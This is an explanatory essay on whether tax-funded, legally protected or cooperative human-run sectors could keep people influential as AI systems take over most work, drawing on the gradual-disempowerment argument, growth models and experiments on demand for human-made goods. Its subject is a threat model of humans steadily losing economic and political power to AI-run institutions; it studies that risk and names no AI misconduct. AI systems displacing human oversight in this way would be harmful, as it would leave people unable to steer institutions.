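# Would shielded human-run sectors preserve meaningful human influence in an AI-run economy?

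## What a shielded human-run sector is, and what it is supposed to preserve

A shielded human-run sector is a part of the economy where people do the work and make the decisions, and where some arrangement means they don't have to match AI-run competitors on cost. Possible examples include a public school system, a nonprofit care home, a worker cooperative, a profession that the law reserves for people, and a trade whose customers insist on a human. An AI-run sector is a part of the economy where AI systems do most of the work and make most operating decisions, regardless of who owns it.

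Some people who expect AI to take over most work hope that shielded sectors would let humans keep a say over society. Human influence here means people's ability to change what large institutions do, through income, ownership, withheld work, votes or vetoes. One example of a shielded sector would be a tax-funded hospital system staffed by people, from the porters to the medical director, in a country where AI systems do most other work. Patients would get human care and staff would get wages. It is harder to tell whether patients or staff could still affect what happens outside the hospitals, which depends on why people had influence in the first place.

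### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human participation. These systems serve people fairly well at present, but the paper argues that nothing in the systems themselves guarantees it. They serve people partly because of explicit action, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The paper suggests that implicit influence may matter more. Economies and states need human labor and thought to function, so they have had to keep people fed, schooled and more or less willing.

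In the economy this dependence is circular. Kulveit and colleagues cite US figures showing that consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and that labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and she has the money mainly because others pay for her work. If AI labor replaces hers, she loses her wage and, unless redistribution on an unprecedented scale makes up for it, most of her influence as a customer.

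States have also needed people as taxpayers, administrators and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues trace mass schooling and wider political rights partly to that need, and they point out that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with humans, who can refuse an order. States would depend less on people in each of these ways if AI systems generated the tax revenue, ran the offices and did the policing. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil rents instead of taxes on their citizens' work, as an existing example of governments that depend less on their people. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a "token tax" on AI, draws the same comparison.

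This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system follows its instructions. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to firms that hand decisions to faster AI systems. People see less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which makes them easier to replace. Firms that profit from the change can use the money to lobby against limits on it, so people's loss of influence in the economy tends to spread to politics.

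Within a single industry, the change may be abrupt. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of firms that employ humans, machines or both. Firms that mix the two can reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. But if the industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement that makes AI production cheaper can eliminate all the human-only firms. A human-run hospital that had to compete on price with machine-run clinics would be in this second kind of market, which is why the hope of preserving human influence requires a shield.

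People disagree about how much of the larger argument to believe. Kulveit and colleagues argue from a chain of incentives, illustrated with historical examples, but give no probability of their own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress in AI. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours calls the problem potentially very important but lists several reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI might help people solve it and that AI systems that aren't actively scheming may be very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe.

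A more basic objection concerns ownership. AI-run firms would presumably still have shareholders, who would receive the profits. On this view the danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, which is bad but different from humans as such losing it. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that AI labor may run too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, including owners. They also cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people, so the example shows one group of human owners losing to another and doesn't fully answer the objection. The two outcomes would look much the same to a nurse who owns no shares, because either would leave her only her job, her union and her vote as ways to influence the economy.

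### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, because they own capital or because the state redistributes income to them, but labor's share of GDP falls toward zero and they have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans depend on.

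Under absolute disempowerment, the hospital can't pay for its electricity. Under relative disempowerment, it may be the best hospital anyone has ever worked in, with more nurses per ward than today, and still have no effect on what the economy around it builds. Kulveit and colleagues offer a parallel from culture. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and spread it more widely, so in some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, yet they remain marginal within the states they live in.

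Whether people can regain lost influence also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational failure modes, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. On that definition, a shielded sector might be worth having even if it gave people little influence at the time, provided it preserved a realistic means of regaining influence later.

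### What does the shielding

Five kinds of arrangement could protect the hospital system, and they differ in who can take the protection away.

| Shield | What it would do for the hospital system | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Public budget | Taxes cover the costs, so the hospital need not win patients on price | The legislature or the finance ministry |
| Ownership rule | A nonprofit or cooperative runs it, with no outside investors who want a higher return | The members or trustees, or lawmakers who change the legal form |
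| Law | Only a licensed human may diagnose, prescribe or operate | The legislature, a regulator or a court |
| Contract | A union agreement bars management from replacing staff with AI | Either side, when the agreement runs out |
| Buyers' preference | Patients choose human doctors even where AI care costs less | Patients, one at a time |

An ownership rule is probably the weakest of these on its own. It removes pressure from investors but not from customers, so a cooperative clinic that charges double will still lose patients unless they value what makes it different. A law is unusual because it also binds rivals. If only humans may diagnose, no AI-run clinic can legally open across the road, whereas a public budget would not prevent one from opening.

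Protecting an organization also does not necessarily protect the people who work in it. A state that funds a hospital generously may spend the money on AI systems and let the radiologists go. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to be tempted to replace their own officials too, since AI systems may cost less in the long run. A budget or ownership rule must therefore include some commitment to human staff for the sector to count as human-run.

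Public money protects an organization partly through its managers' expectations. The economist János Kornai uses the term "soft budget constraint" for an organization's expectation that somebody else will cover its losses. Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, stresses that the term refers to this expectation, right or wrong, and not to the rescue itself. Directors who expect a rescue spend accordingly. The expectation varies in strength, like a probability between 0 and 1, and grows with past bailouts, political contacts or the knowledge that patients have nowhere else to go. Kornai's data cover 42 Hungarian hospitals in financial trouble in mid-2002. None of them closed or merged from 2000 to 2006, although in most of those years at least 15 ended the year in trouble. Of the 30 organizations in a large rescue program in 2002, 16 had already benefited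 from the previous one in 1996. Then the government became stricter, and in 2007 five of the 42 closed or merged. A soft budget constraint could keep a human-staffed hospital going long after AI-run clinics had become cheaper, but the Hungarian case shows how quickly the payer can withdraw the guarantee.

### How large these sectors are now

Official counts of jobs by type of employer give a rough idea of the share of the economy that budgets and ownership rules could cover. There are no official counts for shielded human-run sectors themselves.

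Government is by far the largest part. The OECD's *Employment in general government* reports that government averaged 18.4% of total employment across member countries in 2023, with Chile, Japan and Korea below 10% and Norway at 30.1%. *Public Employment in Europe* (2026), from the Austrian public administration research center KDZ, gives 18.8% for the European Union in the same year. For the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Public sector employment, UK* (2026), estimates 6.21 million public-sector jobs in June 2026, or 18.0% of people in employment. The National Health Service accounts for 2.07 million of those jobs, or a third.

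Nonprofits and cooperatives are smaller. Charitable nonprofits in the United States had 12.8 million jobs in 2022, or 9.9% of private-sector employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS)'s *Nonprofit Sector Research Data*. Two thirds of those jobs were in health care and social assistance. *Benchmarking the socio-economic performance of the EU Social Economy* (Carini, Galera and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 11.5 million people, 6.3% of the employed, in the EU's "social economy" of cooperatives, mutual societies, associations, foundations and social enterprises. Most of the data come from 2021, but the European Commission's *Mid-term review of the action plan for the social economy* (2026) still uses the figure. Cooperatives provide 3.3 million of these jobs, which works out at a little under 2% of employment.

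Government and the social economy together account for about a quarter of EU employment, but that sum is crude. The OECD notes that some countries employ most of their doctors and teachers directly while others rely on private or nonprofit organizations inside publicly funded systems, so the same hospital can be counted differently in different countries. The sum also leaves out trades that law, contract or customers' preference might protect. It is also a headcount, which doesn't measure how much these people decide. Output would be a useful second measure, but Carini and colleagues found value-added data for only eleven member states, incomplete in half of them.

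### The hope, and the verdict on it

The hope is that keeping a minority of the economy in human hands would let people keep changing what institutions in the rest of it do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest versions of this idea among their remedies. One is progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, partly to subsidize human participation in key sectors. Another is rules that require human oversight of critical decisions or limit AI autonomy in particular domains. The hospital system would fit both, since it could be subsidized to employ people and the law might require a human to make certain decisions there.

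They think interventions that limit AI influence will "likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to something more robust. One reason is that such limits usually give up value, and the more value they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. The other is that the limits work much less well unless most countries adopt them, because otherwise the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

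The hospital illustrates the point about circumvention. As AI improves, an AI-run clinic's advantage over human care in cost and results grows, and more people stand to gain from a way around the rule. These include a finance ministry looking for savings, a manager who has an AI system write treatment plans for doctors to sign, and eventually patients who would do better elsewhere. The argument is much weaker where buyers' preference is the shield, since a patient who would rather pay for a human doctor doesn't feel she is giving anything up. Kulveit and colleagues make both points in a few lines, without a model, and their word "mostly" leaves room for exceptions. It seems fair to treat their verdict as a strong presumption, but one that particular sectors might still overcome.

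### Four kinds of influence

"Keeping a say" can mean several things, and a sector could preserve some of them while losing the others.

Income is the most obvious thing to preserve. Wages for human work give people purchasing power, and through it some influence over what the economy produces. The hospital system would preserve this for its staff for as long as the funding lasted. But if the state makes up for what people lose in the market, people come to depend on the state, which gains economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Nurses are better placed than people who live on a basic income, because they give the state something in return. How much better depends on whether the state could get the same care from other people or from machines.

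A group's leverage is the harm it can cause others by withdrawing its work, and so the concessions it can win. Leverage comes from being hard to replace, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose it wherever AI alternatives exist. Income and leverage have gone together for most workers, but a shield can preserve the wage without preserving the bargaining power. For example, a subsidy can keep a nurse in her job long after an AI system could do it, but it can't make her any harder to replace.

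Formal decision rights are votes, board seats, required signatures and vetoes. They are attractive because they can outlast the economic importance of the people who hold them, but they can also stop giving those people real influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state where politicians still formally make the decisions but rely on AI systems to advise them on what to pass, draft it, and explain existing law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction between formal authority and effective influence. In the hospital, the equivalent is a doctor who must approve every treatment plan but has neither the time nor the knowledge to reject one.

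Her knowledge belongs to the remaining kind of influence, skill, which is the ability to do the work and to judge whether somebody else has done it well. People need this ability to judge what they are signing, and it bears most directly on whether they could take a function back later. Skill takes years to acquire, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in it as soon as they anticipate automation. A hospital that trains young surgeons on real operations preserves the ability to operate in the population. If it instead pays its existing surgeons the same wages to watch a machine operate, that ability is lost as they retire.

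## How the sector's share changes when the AI-run economy grows faster

All four kinds of influence would be easier to keep if human-run sectors stayed a large part of the economy. But a protected sector can keep all its workers and still shrink relative to an AI-run sector that grows much faster. How much it shrinks depends on whether we measure output in goods or in money.

### The share of output

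A sector's real share is its share of the quantity of output. Let H be the quantity that the human-run sector produces in a year and A the quantity that the AI-run sector produces, and let them grow at yearly rates gH and gA. Each year the ratio H/A changes by the factor

(1 + gH) / (1 + gA)

Suppose, for illustration, that the human-run sector starts with 30% of output, so H/A is 30/70, or about 0.43, and that its output grows by 2% a year while AI-run output grows by 20%. Each year the ratio changes by a factor of 1.02/1.20 = 0.85, a fall of 15%. After 10 years it is 0.084, a real share of about 8%. After 20 years the real share is 1.6%.

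After 20 years, the human-run sector produces 49% more than it did at the start, while the AI-run sector produces 38 times its starting output. Starting with a bigger human-run sector doesn't help much. If people had kept half of the economy instead of 30%, the sector's real share after 20 years would be just under 4%, and the extra protection would have delayed the decline by about five years. The difference in growth rates matters far more. If AI-run output grew by only 5% a year, a sector that started at 30% would still have 19% of output after 20 years.

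### The share of spending

A sector's spending share is its share of the money people spend. It can rise while the sector's real share falls, because goods that become scarce relative to everything else usually become more expensive. The size of the price increase depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between two goods when their relative price changes. If the relative price of human-run goods rises by 1%, people buy about 2% less of them relative to AI-run goods when σ is 2, and about 0.5% less when σ is 0.5.

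The same relationship also works in reverse. If σ is constant, the relative price of human-run goods moves as the quantity ratio H/A to the power −1/σ. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on human-run goods to spending on AI-run goods moves as

(H/A)^(1 − 1/σ)

In the example, H/A falls to about 1/26 of its starting value over 20 years. The human-run sector therefore keeps its spending share only if its relative price rises 26-fold. With σ = 0.5, the price rises about 670-fold, and the spending share climbs from 30% to 92%. With σ = 2, the price rises only about fivefold, and the share drops to 8%.

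| σ | Relative price of human-run goods after 20 years | Spending share after 10 years | Spending share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 670 times the starting price | 69% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 58 times | 39% | 49% |
| 1 | 26 times | 30% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 13 times | 24% | 18% |
| 2 | 5 times | 16% | 8% |

The results differ so widely because σ sets the exponent on a ratio that has changed 26-fold, and that exponent changes sign at σ = 1. If both sectors grew at the same rate, σ wouldn't matter. The faster the AI-run sector grows, the more the human-run sector's share depends on σ.

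A constant σ is also a strong assumption over such a range. When a human-run service costs 670 times as much relative to other things as it used to, anyone who can offer a tolerable AI-run version at a hundredth of the price will profit enormously. The incentive to get around the shield therefore rises with the price.

### Evidence on the elasticity

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists lack the data they would need on consumer demand elasticities. He suggests asking people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and then what they would pay for the same service with one task left to a human.

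The historical evidence is indirect. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often lose share in GDP while slow-growing ones gain it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) takes this observation as its starting point. For example, farming became far more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so they spent more of their money on other things. That pattern fits a σ below 1. Coal in Britain about two centuries ago is an example on the other side, because as it became cheaper, people used so much more of it that total spending on coal rose.

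But the farming evidence compares food with other things, such as haircuts, so it is weak evidence of how readily people would switch from a human haircut to a machine haircut. For a human-run hospital, σ could be low against AI-made cars and very high against an AI-run clinic that treats the same illnesses. The type of shield therefore matters. If a law reserves diagnosis for humans, only the low σ is relevant, because patients can't switch to the AI-run clinic. They still can if the hospital is protected only by a public budget.

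### Growth models in which labor keeps its share

Economists have mostly modeled labor's share of income rather than a human-run sector's share of spending. The two shares are equal if the human-run sector pays out all its revenue as wages and the AI-run sector pays no wages.

Aghion and colleagues build a model that works this way. GDP combines many tasks, with σ below 1 between them. People do the tasks that nobody has automated yet, and capital does the rest. Let β be the automated fraction of tasks, K the stock of capital and L the number of workers. The ratio of capital's share to labor's share is then

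(β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

The second term has the same exponent as the spending formula above. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, but accumulating capital lowers it, because the prices of automated goods fall faster than the quantities people buy rise. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, yet labor still ends up with about two thirds of income because the few remaining human tasks are essential and expensive.

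This result holds only if automation is the only kind of technical progress, so the machines themselves don't keep improving. Automation also can't go too fast relative to investment, or capital's share can approach 100%, as Aghion and colleagues note. And some tasks must always be left to humans, because labor is no longer essential if machines can do everything.

A durable shield would meet that last condition through law instead of technical difficulty. If rules held β below 1 forever while capital kept accumulating, labor's share in this model would rise. But growth would be slower, and Aghion and colleagues describe it as limited by what is essential and hard to improve. In the worked example with σ = 0.5, growth weighted by each sector's share of spending is only about 3.5% a year after 20 years, even though AI-run output is still growing by 20%. To keep the shield in place, voters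 and governments would have to keep forgoing a lot of growth.

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) considers the case where σ is above 1. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, describes a simulation with a constant labor force, technical progress that makes capital 10% more effective each year, and a σ of 1.25 between labor and information capital. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same. Nordhaus tested six predictions of this kind of model against economic data, and four had the wrong sign. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up but was slowing, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, which also reports his conclusion that no such acceleration is likely before 2100.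 The tests show that the economy hadn't visibly started on that path when he collected the data, but they can't be used to estimate σ between human-run and AI-run services, because AI-run services barely existed then.

### Restrepo's model, and two replies

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achieved and that computing power, or "compute", keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, because he assumes computers can control the necessary machines. It also includes work with a human touch, because he thinks enough compute would make up for its absence. He suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

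Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand as the economy grows, or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include energy production, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded. It might include hospitality, crafts and judging court cases. Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

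In both cases a worker can earn no more than the cost of the compute that would replace her. This limit explains most of the disagreement with Aghion and colleagues. In the example with σ = 0.5, the relative price of human-run services rose 670-fold. If an AI version were available at 100 times the starting price, the price would stop rising there, and AI would supply any further growth.

So wages stay positive but stop following output, and labor's share of GDP tends to zero. That share can't exceed human brains' share of all computing power, human and machine. By Restrepo's figures, one brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion people perform up to roughly 10^28. Today's machines perform about 10^21, but he cites an estimate that machines could eventually reach 10^54.

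Some human-run work survives without any shield because it pays too little for anyone to bother automating it. Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level. He imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a "no-AGI zone", where they produce exactly as people did before AGI and earn the old wages. A competitive economy already puts workers where they add most to output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone. The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AI-run economy for it. Even when the argument works, it shows only that the level of wages holds up. Labor's share still goes to zero, which is relative disempowerment.

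Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of the paper's assumptions in *Discussion*, a formal comment on it. They doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, since human struggle is part of what sports fans pay for. They also point out that people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo's setup and the spending formula above both leave out this effect. It could favor the sectors that people hope to protect, but only if richer people want human-run versions of them.

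Their doubts about compute are harder to assess. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. But those numbers are old and don't cover the specialized chips that run AI. Thompson and colleagues say those chips have kept improving for longer. They also report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. A slowdown would postpone Restrepo's limit, perhaps for a long time. If compute stopped growing altogether, labor might keep a positive share.

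*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025), a short reply to an earlier draft, focuses on physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often need far more computation than logic or mathematics. Bara assumes that some essential physical task can never be automated at any price and that σ between physical and cognitive work is exactly 1. Labor's share then settles at a constant equal to the weight of physical work in production.

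The constant follows almost directly from the assumptions. In Bara's own numerical example, labor's share eventually falls to zero because physical work can be automated, though replacing an hour of it takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. The two kinds of work have equal weight, and compute grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years, which leaves labor with half of income. It can take over physical work after about 92 years, and labor's share is zero by year 100. If compute doubled every year instead, the 92 years would shrink to about 27.

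A legal ban on AI doing certain work could have the same effect as Bara's impossible task, because additional compute wouldn't make it legal for AI to do that work. The ban would have to last indefinitely and cover work that the rest of the economy can't do without. If the protected work is supplementary in Restrepo's sense, its quantity and price stay bounded while output grows, so its share of spending approaches zero despite the ban.

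### Whether money leaks out of the human economy

Patel put a more intuitive argument to Imas and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch. People will want some services from other people, such as a ballet or a coffee from a human barista, but they will also want things that machines make. So part of what people earn from each other will go to the machine economy, while machines building factories for other machines won't spend money on human baristas. Patel asked whether the human economy must therefore become a smaller and smaller share of the total.

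Imas was reluctant to forecast. Two centuries ago, David Ricardo worried that machines would take over the jobs of his day. He was right about those jobs, but people spent the savings on services, which created other work. Trammell pointed out that nobody has yet automated the whole supply chain of any good. Even for American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the value when the whole supply chain is counted. He agreed that fully automated supply chains would be something new, but said they could either raise or lower capital's share. If people soon have enough machine-made goods, the value of an extra one falls faster than the quantity rises, so capital's share could fall.

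Patel also had the intuition that trillions of robots must absorb more spending than a few billion humans, but immediately saw a problem with it. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling.

All three speakers took more seriously the next objection, that machines also make new kinds of things. Trammell suggested that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have expected people to get their fill of yurts, yogurt and horse transport and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. He expects something similar in future, and Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) sets out his reasons.

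Some simple accounting helps to locate the leak. Suppose people spend a fraction m of their consumption on human-run services, which earn W in total. The AI-run sector earns P, which goes to its owners or to the state. They consume a fraction c of it and reinvest the rest in machines. Leaving aside what human-run services themselves buy from AI-run suppliers, W = m(W + cP), and so

W/P = mc / (1 − m)

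If m is a half and the owners consume all their income, W equals P. All the money spent on machine-made goods returns as spending by owners and the state, so human-run services keep half of total income. If owners consume only a fifth of their income and reinvest the rest in machines, the human-run share drops to 17%. If they consume nothing, it drops to zero, however much people prefer human service. The 92% in the earlier example is likewise a share of consumption only. If four fifths of AI-run income went into more machines, human-run services would receive about 69% of all spending.

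So Patel's conclusion depends on what the owners do with their wealth, since it doesn't follow from the fact that machines don't drink coffee. He argued that Mark Zuckerberg could turn his Meta shares into dividends and spend them on human services, but keeps most of his wealth invested. Trammell agreed that people whose desire for capital is never satisfied will save more and end up with most of the wealth, at which point capital's share approaches 100%. Imas replied that most people accumulate wealth partly for status and admiration, and that past tycoons built libraries. Trammell answered that some tycoons did want to accumulate indefinitely, but their heirs and foundations spent the money. Neither side had data. Still, a few very patient owners would be enough to push capital's share toward 100%, so investment is a more serious threat to the human-run share than consumer tastes are.

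### Budgets set in advance

A public budget can fund the human-run sector regardless of buyers' preferences, so the sector's share depends on how the government defines its funding commitment. Suppose that in the original example taxes pay for the whole human-run sector, and we measure its budget by the quantity of AI-run goods it could buy. The budget starts at 30 units, while the AI-run sector produces 70.

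If the government keeps a promise to hold the sector's budget constant in real terms, the sector still gets 30 units after 20 years. By then the AI-run sector produces 2,684 units, so the human-run share of spending is 1.1%. Nurses and teachers can buy as much as before, and the government can truthfully say it has made no cuts.

A promise of 30% of output keeps the spending share at 30% by definition, whatever σ is. The budget then grows to 1,150 units, 38 times its original size. But the sector provides only 49% more care and teaching, so the public pays about 26 times as much for each unit, measured in AI-run goods. This is the promise that would preserve the sector's weight, but the sector would look like worse value every year to anyone comparing it with an AI-run alternative.

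A government might instead promise a service level, such as a certain number of nurses per patient. The cost then depends on what nurses could earn elsewhere. If human work is scarce and people value it highly, this promise may cost more than promising a fixed fraction of output. If nurses have few other options, it may cost very little, and the sector's share of spending will fall while its wards remain fully staffed.

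### Why a spending share is not yet influence

In the example with σ = 0.5, human-run services receive 92% of consumer spending while the AI-run sector produces 98% of the goods. The services' share of spending is high because the AI-run sector's goods have become so cheap that people spend little on them. But whoever runs that sector still decides what it builds, and low prices don't make those decisions less important.

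Their pay would still give workers in the human-run sector some influence. They would be the main customers for AI-made consumer goods, so firms selling those goods would have to consider what they like. They would have much less influence over the machines that owners order for their own projects. The income might also go to very few people. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep labor's share up while typical wages fell toward zero as a fraction of GDP.

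A high price doesn't necessarily give workers bargaining power either. Fans may pay a great deal for a human concert, but if the musicians strike, only the concert is lost and the AI-run economy keeps running. Thompson and colleagues add that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AI firms overwhelming political power, and income might then no longer depend on what people contribute.

Restrepo's basic model illustrates the difference between income and influence, because total wages are at least as high as before AGI. Yet he writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed."

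## Whether people will pay for human work and human decisions

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can substitute for a person. That assumption fails if patients care enough about having a human doctor, and the cost of a machine then no longer limits what the doctor can charge. The economist Alex Imas uses "relational sector" for goods and services like this, whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. Phil Trammell, also an economist, calls a good "human-intrinsic" if it includes human work by definition. A concert by human players is one example, because a robot that played the same notes perfectly would be providing a different good.

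Imas and Trammell agree that such goods exist. They disagree about how much people will spend on them once machines can make everything else.

### Imas's case for a relational sector

*What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) starts with the example of Starbucks. The company brought in more coffee-making machines to save on staff, then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. The example is useful because machines that could make the coffee had been available for years, although some of these changes, such as better seats, don't depend on having staff.

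His main argument is that as AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, people become richer in real terms, and richer people want different things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) studied how economies moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Imas reports their estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of this shift, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. The spending formula in the previous section leaves out this income effect, so it may understate the future share of human services.

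Household budgets support the same conclusion. In 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households also spend a larger fraction of their budgets on things that take a lot of labor to produce. But these households were buying human services when machines couldn't provide most of them, so their spending doesn't show that they would still hire a nanny if a robot could look after children just as well for a tenth of the price.

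Imas accepts that labor's share may fall. He claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy, which would keep labor's share from reaching zero, and he thinks the argument works best for rich countries. Besides artists, he has in mind teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hospitality staff. He says education, care, hospitality and similar local services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure doesn't show how many of them do work that customers would pay extra to have done by a person, and Imas told Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational.

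### Experiments on exclusivity and human-made art

Imas thinks demand for human work will be harder to satisfy than demand for food, since people want some things partly because others want them and can't have them. He takes this idea of "mimetic desire" from the literary scholar René Girard.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested the idea in four studies. In one, participants named the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the experiment. When the experimenters publicly announced that they would bar a random subset of participants from buying it, the others offered nearly 50% more. Another study auctioned the shirt to groups of six. When the experimenters randomly barred two people in a group from bidding, the other four bid nearly 60% more on average than people in groups where all six could bid, despite having less competition.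 When bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the shirt less than they did, bids stayed close to the level seen without exclusion.

The other two studies used a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Buyers offered more when more of the other people in their group might be barred, unless they learned that those people wanted the print less than they did. In the last study, 100 people valued the print in two scenarios, one in which everyone could buy it and one in which only a random 60 could. The median offer was 50% higher when only 60 could buy it. Imas's essay describes the effect of exclusion as a rough doubling, considerably more than these published figures.

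None of this involves AI. Even if a machine printed the T-shirt, the seller could still turn people away. A newer experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel makes the connection to human work. In it, people bid for physical art prints with different descriptions of AI's role in making them. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-generated work. He suggests that people see anything an AI helped to make as reproducible, however few copies exist.

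Imas told Patel that participants paid real money and that different groups saw different descriptions, with either one copy or 500. A single human-made print fetched much more than a single AI-made one. The price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but he said the number of copies made "no difference" for the AI-made print. That doesn't match the 21% in his essay, which also doesn't give the number of bidders. So the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

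A premium for exclusivity is also a poor basis for a large sector, because it shrinks as the good becomes common. If a public hospital gives every patient a human nurse, no patient gets anything exclusive. Exclusion may not even increase total spending. If the price rises by 50% but sales fall by 40%, revenue falls by 10%. This fits with Imas and Madarász's finding that excluding buyers in the last study would raise a seller's profit only if each print cost at least $2 to supply. Imas also believes that people value empathy and connection for their own sake. That preference could support a much larger sector, but the experiments on exclusion don't measure it.

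### How a mild preference could take over spending

Trammell's essay for Forethought shows that human work could dominate spending even if people care about it only a little. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the quantity of human work. Trammell supposes that the person's utility is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods alone can provide up to 10 units of utility. Human work can add at most 1 more, and nobody needs human work to live well.

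Prices in a competitive market are proportional to marginal utility, the value of one more unit. That is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. Spending on machine-made goods divided by spending on human work is therefore

10K e^−K / (L e^−L)

Human work can't multiply as machines can, so suppose L stays at 1 while K grows.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human work |
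|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 7 | 85% |
| 10 | 99% |

As K increases, e^−K eventually falls faster than K rises. People then have so many machine-made goods that another unit is worth almost nothing to them, and they would rather spend the money on a concert. In the previous section's terms, the elasticity of substitution falls as machine-made goods increase. Any smooth curve with diminishing returns and an upper limit on what machine-made goods can provide gives the same result.

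Human work is also a luxury in this model. In the row where K is 5, a person with an average budget spends about half of it on human work, but someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none. As a person's budget grows without limit, the share spent on human work approaches five sixths.

Trammell thinks standard growth models underrate this possibility. Many of them treat output as a single substance that people can either consume or turn into machines. In such a model, labor can keep its share of income only if it remains necessary for building machines, which is unlikely once robots can build robots. But consumers might want human singers even if nobody cares who builds the robots.

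### Why Trammell expects machines to win anyway

Trammell doesn't believe the model's prediction, mainly because he expects new inventions to keep raising the limit of 10 on what machine-made goods can provide. The Mongolian economist in the previous section, who expected singers to take over spending, treated that limit as fixed. But people later invented cars and smartphones, which do things no number of horses could.

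Trammell illustrates the same point with soft drinks. If the only alternative to Coke had been ever more 7Up, people would have grown tired of 7Up, and Coke's share of spending on soda would have risen. Instead, companies kept introducing new drinks, and the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Having a human behind a product might likewise be just one of a growing number of features that attract buyers.

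Hubmer's data also fit this account. Capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer households buy more labor-intensive things. Both should have raised labor's share of income in the United States, but he finds that it fell because new technology made capital useful in more ways.

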